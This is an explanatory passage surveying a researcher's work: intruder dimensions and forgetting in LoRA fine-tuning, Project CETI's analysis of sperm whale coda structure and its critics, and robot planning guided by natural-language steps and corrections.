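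LoRA and full fine-tuning often reach about the same accuracy. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) examined whether they also reach the same solution. Reece Shuttleworth led the work at MIT, and Sharma is the last of the four authors. The team compared the singular vectors of each weight matrix before and after fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning left the most important vectors largely unchanged, while LoRA often added what the team called intruder dimensions, new singular vectors with large singular values.

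A singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix is an intruder dimension if its cosine with every original singular vector is below a chosen threshold. The cosine is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way and 0 for two at right angles. A vector can have a low cosine with all the original singular vectors, even though they cover every direction in the space, because the squares of a unit vector's cosines with such a set only have to add up to 1. For example, a unit vector spread evenly over 4,096 directions has a squared cosine of 1/4,096 with each, and so a cosine of 1/64.

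Adding a random direction to a matrix should create an intruder dimension if the addition is larger than the matrix's top singular value. LoRA's updates are similarly confined to a few directions. Multiplying B by A also seems to matter, because intruder dimensions became much rarer when the team froze A and trained only B. A Llama 2 model fine-tuned on mathematics with r = 2,048 had none. LoRA doesn't always produce more intruder dimensions than full fine-tuning, though. In Llama 2 models fine-tuned on code, the two methods produced similar numbers when the team counted across the whole matrix rather than only among the top singular vectors.

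### Do intruder dimensions cause forgetting?

Fine-tuning often makes a model worse at what it could do before. LoRA usually causes less of this forgetting than full fine-tuning, as Biderman, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2024) found for programming and mathematics in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. Shuttleworth and colleagues found the same even when both methods did equally well on the new task. But LoRA models trained with high learning rates (large steps in training) had many intruder dimensions and forgot more than fully fine-tuned models.

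Across their RoBERTa runs, the rank correlation between the number of intruder dimensions and the amount of forgetting was 0.971, where 1 would mean that models with more intruder dimensions always forgot more. For Llama 2 it was 0.59. Neither model showed a significant correlation between intruder dimensions and accuracy on the new task. These correlations compare models at different stages of training, and longer training could increase both intruder dimensions and forgetting, so they don't establish that intruder dimensions cause forgetting.

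To test the link directly, the team multiplied the singular value of the top intruder dimension in each matrix by a factor below 1 and measured the model again. The table shows the percentage changes for Llama 2.

| Fine-tuned on | LoRA rank | Accuracy, factor 0.3 | Forgetting, factor 0.3 | Accuracy, factor 0.7 | Forgetting, factor 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 16 | −15.0 | −46.5 | −2.7 | −28.2 |
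| Mathematics | 64 | −5.8 | −29.1 | +0.3 | −14.2 |
| Mathematics | 256 | −0.1 | −33.3 | +0.5 | −15.5 |
| Code | 16 | −1.6 | −37.5 | −0.1 | −13.2 |
| Code | 64 | −5.0 | −12.7 | +0.3 | −4.3 |
| Code | 256 | −4.3 | −12.8 | −0.9 | −7.0 |

The paper highlights the third row, where a factor of 0.3 reduced forgetting by a third and lowered accuracy by only 0.1%, the smallest accuracy loss of the six at that factor. A factor of 0.7 is a safer choice, since it reduced forgetting in every case and never lowered accuracy by more than 2.7%.

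In the RoBERTa models, the team also shrank neighboring singular vectors that came from the original model. This made forgetting worse, so shrinking just any large component doesn't help. That is good evidence that intruder dimensions cause some of LoRA's forgetting. They can't be the main cause of forgetting in general, because fully fine-tuned models usually forget more and have almost no intruder dimensions among their top singular vectors.

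The problem may grow when a model learns several tasks one after another. The team trained RoBERTa on six tasks, permanently adding each LoRA change to the weights before starting the next task. LoRA and full fine-tuning did equally well on the first task, but the LoRA models then lost their earlier skills faster. Those with the lowest ranks, which had the most intruder dimensions, did worst. Shuttleworth and colleagues attribute this to the accumulation of intruder dimensions, though they didn't test that explanation by shrinking them in this experiment. Their results support keeping a separate LoRA change for each task instead of merging them into one model.

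### When LoRA is good enough

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) is more favorable to LoRA. The AI developer compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on newer Llama and Qwen models, searching for the best learning rate for each. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets if it covered all the layers, especially the MLPs. It fell behind when the dataset held more information than LoRA's few parameters could store.

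In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its answers, even r = 1 was enough. Thinking Machines Lab attributes this to how little information the model has to learn. In one experiment, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems. If each attempt provides about one bit, the model had only about 320,000 bits to learn, while a rank-one LoRA for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters.

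These findings are compatible with those of Shuttleworth and colleagues because they concern how well a model learns the new task, not what it forgets. The two may conflict over the learning rate, however. Thinking Machines Lab found that the best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, while Shuttleworth and colleagues found that higher rates produced more intruder dimensions and more forgetting. A rate chosen only for its results on the new task could therefore be too high if the model must also keep its old skills.

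## What has she found about whale communication and robots?

Sharma and her colleagues have only recordings of sperm whales' clicks to work from, whereas she can edit a language model's weights and run it again to see what changes.

### Project CETI and codas

Project CETI, the Cetacean Translation Initiative, is a nonprofit founded in 2020 that studies sperm whales off the Caribbean island of Dominica. Its researchers include marine biologists, linguists, roboticists and computer scientists. Sharma worked on its machine learning team, and in MIT News she compared understanding whale communication to contacting an alien species.

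Sperm whales communicate in codas, bursts of 3 to 40 clicks that usually last less than two seconds. They exchange codas when they socialize, often between deep dives for food. Biologists had sorted codas by the timing of their clicks into about 150 types worldwide, including 21 in the Caribbean. Clans of whales use different sets of types, so a coda can help identify the caller's clan. But 21 types seemed too few for animals with such complex social lives.

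In *Contextual and combinatorial structure in sperm whale vocalisations* (2024), Sharma, Gero and colleagues looked for further structure in 8,719 codas recorded from one clan between 2005 and 2018. The recordings include at least 60 of the clan's about 400 members. To study which whales called when, the team used a smaller set of 3,948 codas recorded by tags attached to the whales with suction cups.

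The work began with a new way to plot whale clicks. The New York Times (2024) reports that biologists had displayed clicks as dots along a single line, which Sharma found hard to read when whales called over each other. She instead put the time within each coda on the vertical axis and the time within the whole exchange on the horizontal axis, which made gradual changes from one coda to the next visible.

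The team describes each coda by four features. The table shows them for a common Caribbean coda called 1+1+3, which has two separate clicks followed by three quick ones. The individual gaps and the rubato durations are invented for illustration.

| Feature | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rhythm | The relative spacing of the clicks | Gaps of 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 seconds |
| Tempo | The typical duration that the coda is closest to | The same pattern lasting about 0.8, 1 or 1.25 seconds |
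| Rubato | A gradual change in duration over successive codas of the same rhythm and tempo | 0.80, then 0.83, then 0.86 seconds |
| Ornamentation | An extra click at the end that neighboring codas lack | A sixth click after the usual five |

In *What are sperm whales saying?*, a report for the US broadcaster NPR, Sommer credits machine learning with detecting these differences. The paper relies mainly on the plots and on standard statistical tests.

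### Evidence for the four features

Biologists knew that codas of the same type vary in duration, but had treated this variation as unexplained. To test whether it was random, the team compared successive codas from the same whale. Their durations differed by 0.05 seconds on average, compared with the 0.08 seconds expected if duration depended only on the coda's type. The changes in duration also tended to continue in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.57 between one change and the next across series of three codas. Random variation around a fixed value would make this correlation negative, because an unusually long coda would usually come between two shorter ones.

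Whales also matched the duration of each other's codas. When codas from two whales overlapped, their durations differed by 0.099 seconds on average, compared with an expected 0.129 seconds. Sometimes the durations matched even though the codas had different numbers of clicks. The paper concludes that whales perceive and control rubato. That is reasonable, but something affecting both whales, such as excitement, could also bring their timing closer together.

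Extra clicks, called ornaments, occurred in 4% of codas. The team counted a coda's final click as an ornament if the coda had one more click than the nearest coda before or after it, within ten seconds. Without the ornament, these codas resembled their neighbors more closely than the full versions resembled other codas of their assigned rhythm. This supports treating the ornament as an addition to a familiar coda rather than part of a different type. In Project CETI's *Sperm Whale Phonetic Alphabet Proposed for the First Time* (2024), Sharma likens such clicks to a suffix.

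Ornaments were more common at the beginning and end of a whale's series of calls. The odds of a change in who was calling, such as a second whale joining in or falling silent, were 1.56 times as high after an ornamented coda as after an ordinary one. This association is modest and doesn't show that the extra click caused the other whale to change its behavior.

### How many different codas?

The durations clustered around five values, which the team calls tempo types. For rhythm, they used 18 types from earlier research. Multiplying these by two options for ornamentation (present or absent) and three for rubato (getting longer, getting shorter or staying the same) gives

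18 × 5 × 2 × 3 = 540

possible combinations. The paper reports that at least 143 combinations occur frequently. The New York Times gives 156, while Rock-Torcivia (2025), in *AI is decoding whale songs*, mistakenly gives 8,719, which is the number of codas in the dataset.

A larger set of signals can carry more information. Choosing among N equally likely signals conveys log₂ N bits, so 21 types allow at most 4.4 bits per coda and 540 combinations at most 9.1, which is the basis for the paper's estimate that the capacity could be up to twice what earlier work implied. With 143 combinations, the limit would be about 7.2 bits. The true figure would be lower if whales used some combinations much more than others. Capacity is also only an upper limit on the information whales actually exchange.

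The paper's evidence does not fully support its claim that the features can be "freely combined". Every tempo occurs with at least three rhythms, but the paper says only that each rhythm occurs with at least one tempo. Only 22% of the rhythm and tempo combinations can appear both with and without rubato and ornamentation. The paper points out that human languages don't use every possible combination of sound features either.

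The team also says that the study doesn't address what codas mean. To investigate that, researchers would need to play codas to wild whales and observe their responses. The team argues for understanding the structure of codas first, because researchers can then design precise tests, and because experiments could have lasting effects on a vulnerable population.

### Is it a phonetic alphabet?

The paper calls its chart of combinations a "sperm whale phonetic alphabet", by analogy with the International Phonetic Alphabet for human speech. Luke Rendell, a marine biologist at the University of St Andrews, objected to this in The Conversation in May 2024. He found the evidence of synchronized tempo changes exciting, but noted that many animals, from fireflies to primates, synchronize their displays. He saw no evidence that whales arrange different tempos into complex sequences like those of human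 language, and thought there was better evidence of complex sequencing in finches.

Rendell thinks music may be a better comparison, since matching each other's codas could help whales bond. Taylor Hersh, who studies sperm whales at Oregon State University, also suggested the comparison with music to The New York Times, noting that music can affect emotions without conveying information.

The paper's main claim is about the features within a coda, so it could be right even if whales didn't order their codas in complex ways. But the word "alphabet" also suggests that changing one feature can change the message, as in English, where "bat" and "pat" differ mainly in one feature of the first sound. Nobody has shown that whales treat two codas as different messages because one is faster or has an extra click.

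Members of the team differ in how strongly they compare the whales' sounds to language. Shane Gero, the biologist who has followed these whales since 2005, told The New York Times that it was unclear whether the whales turn their sounds into a language. Daniela Rus calls the study "an important step" toward understanding codas as "a true language-like system" in *Could AI Help Humanity Understand Whales?* (Hulick, 2025). Rendell replies in the same article that resemblance to language doesn't matter unless researchers can work out the meaning.

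A later dispute over whale "vowels" concerns different research, led by the linguist Gašper Beguš, on the frequencies within clicks. Science News' *AI eavesdropped on whale chatter. It may have helped find something new* reports that Rendell suspects recording artifacts, and that Stephanie King of the University of Bristol thinks the pattern may reflect how alert the whales are. Beguš and his colleagues have since found that whales use one of the two "vowels" more often amid ship noise. In National Geographic's *When ships are nearby, sperm whales change their calls*, he describes this as perhaps a "first glimpse of meaning". Even if he is right, the finding would not show that rhythm, tempo, rubato or ornamentation has a meaning.

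Davitt, Eckelberry and colleagues (2026) tried out the musical comparison on a small scale in *Using Rhythmic Notation and Musical Analysis on Animal Communication*. They wrote out 31 codas in Western music notation, along with human drumming and random rhythms. The notation fitted the codas almost as accurately as it fitted the drumming, and much better than the random rhythms. In one recording, two whales produced codas of nine and seven clicks that lasted 0.50 and 0.52 seconds on average, which resembles the matching that Sharma and her colleagues described. But Davitt and colleagues present the study as a demonstration of a method, and they cite the Sharma team's account of rhythm and tempo without testing it. The study also uses "tempo" differently, to mean the speed of an underlying beat that a human listener has to choose.

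### Predicting codas and behavior

*WhaleLM* (2025), with Sharma as first author, bears more directly on Rendell's point about sequences. The team trained neural networks to predict the next coda from earlier ones, much as a language model predicts the next word. They altered the training data and measured how the predictions changed. If a network does worse after training on codas in scrambled order, for example, the original order must contain useful information. Shortening the sequence of earlier codas the network receives can show how far back that information goes.

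The team found that the order of codas matters, and that a coda can depend on up to eight earlier codas in the exchange. *Exploring statistical relations between coda sequences of Dominica sperm whale pairs* similarly found that a whale's next coda could be predicted from up to ten preceding codas by its partner. Useful features for prediction included coda duration and the delay between codas.

These results are evidence against codas being isolated signals, but they don't establish grammar. Rubato alone would make a coda's duration partly predictable from earlier ones. Dependence on eight codas also doesn't imply the kind of hierarchy Sharma and others have tested for in transformers, since music and simple repetition can also produce long-range patterns.

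WhaleLM also predicted what the whales were doing and what they would do next, including whether they would dive. Rock-Torcivia reports accuracies of 72% for current behavior and 86% for future actions, but gives no baseline for either. If whales dived after 80% of exchanges, a program that always predicted a dive would be 80% accurate, and 86% would be only a small improvement.

Even a large improvement would not explain why codas predict behavior. Whales may use them to coordinate a dive, or their calling may change as they get ready to leave the surface. Rendell told The New York Times in 2024 that a language model could probably learn to produce whale-like sequences, "but that's all you get." WhaleLM does link codas to behavior, but it provides no evidence that a coda causes another whale to act.

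*WhAM* (Whale Acoustics Model) is separate work that could eventually help with such tests. Paradise, Muralikrishnan and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to fine-tune a transformer trained on music, first on animal sounds and then on about 10,000 codas. WhaleLM uses the timing of clicks, whereas WhAM works with the sound itself. It can turn a recording of a walrus, for instance, into something that sounds like a coda. The paper calls this "translation" but stresses that the term applies only to the sound, not the meaning.

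Five experts could tell the synthetic codas from real ones more often than chance, but in one test they mistook real codas for synthetic ones 36% of the time. Paradise and colleagues say the synthetic codas may not yet be good enough to play to whales.

### Teaching robots skills with a few descriptions

In her robotics research, Sharma uses human language to organize a robot's actions. A task like cooking an egg takes many small movements, but a person would think of it as a few steps, such as finding the egg, picking it up, and finding the microwave.

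In *Skill Induction and Planning with Latent Language*, Sharma, Torralba and Andreas (2021) trained an agent with two parts, a controller and an executor. The controller takes the goal and the steps so far and writes the next step in English. The executor carries out that step through small actions. When the executor outputs a stop signal, the controller writes another step.

The training data consisted of demonstrations, which are sequences of actions and what the agent saw. Only 10% came with written steps, and even those didn't show where one step ended and the next began. The method fills in the missing information by repeating three operations:

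1. **Divide.** It divides each demonstration where the executor finds the actions most probable, given the steps. In the first round, before the executor can do this, a simpler statistical model makes the divisions.
2. **Label.** Another network, trained at first on the demonstrations with written steps, writes a description for each part of the others.
3. **Train.** The controller, the executor and the labeling network learn from the newly divided and labeled demonstrations.

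Each round should give the networks better examples for the next. To guide this process, the method calculates a probability for each part of a demonstration by multiplying the controller's probability of the step by the executor's probability of the actions and the stop signal. Multiplying these values across all the parts gives a score for the whole demonstration.

There are 211,876 ways to divide 50 actions into five consecutive parts, so trying every division would take too long. The method instead finds the best division of the first few actions and extends it, reusing earlier results. The number of comparisons grows with the number of parts times the square of the number of actions, which here is 5 × 50², or 12,500.

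The team tested the agent in ALFRED, a simulated household. It completed about as many tasks as one of the best systems of the time, which made stronger assumptions about the dataset. It also did better than several systems that received more information in both training and testing. Starting from a language model already trained on ordinary text helped. People can also read the agent's plans to see which step it is attempting. The method reduces only the need for written descriptions, and still requires many demonstrations.

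### Correcting a robot in plain English

A robot may also get stuck even when its goal is sensible. Many planners choose movements that minimize a score, such as the distance to the target plus a penalty for collisions. If a box is in the way, moving around it may temporarily increase the distance, so a robot that plans only a short way ahead can stop in front of it.

Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback*, let a person fix this with a sentence. A neural network takes the sentence, an image of the scene and the robot's position, and produces an additional cost for every location. The planner then minimizes

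total cost = task cost + safety cost + language cost

For an instruction such as "stay away from the bottle", the added cost remains in place. An instruction such as "go to the left of the box" replaces the original goal until the robot gets there.

The planner failed on 6.4% of the simulated tasks. One correction fixed 81% of these failures, raising the overall success rate from about 94% to 99%, and a second brought the share of failures fixed to 93%. The method also worked on a real robot arm, but the main training scenes were simple. Each had two objects from the same set of four household objects, and the instructions were generated from templates.

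The paper describes the difference between what a person wants the robot to minimize and what it actually minimizes as a value alignment problem. Its method can reduce that difference, but only when someone notices the robot's mistake and can describe it.

*Learning adaptive planning representations with natural language guidance* (Wong, Mao and colleagues, 2023) introduces Ada, a system that uses a language model's general knowledge to build up a library of high-level actions. Sharma is one of the paper's three lead authors. Ada learns actions that a conventional planner can combine, and the low-level controllers that carry them out. In a small version of Minecraft and in ALFRED, it produced more accurate plans than other methods based on language models and generalized better to complex tasks.

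Sharma has also worked on touch-sensing textiles, electric fish and the restoration of scientific images.
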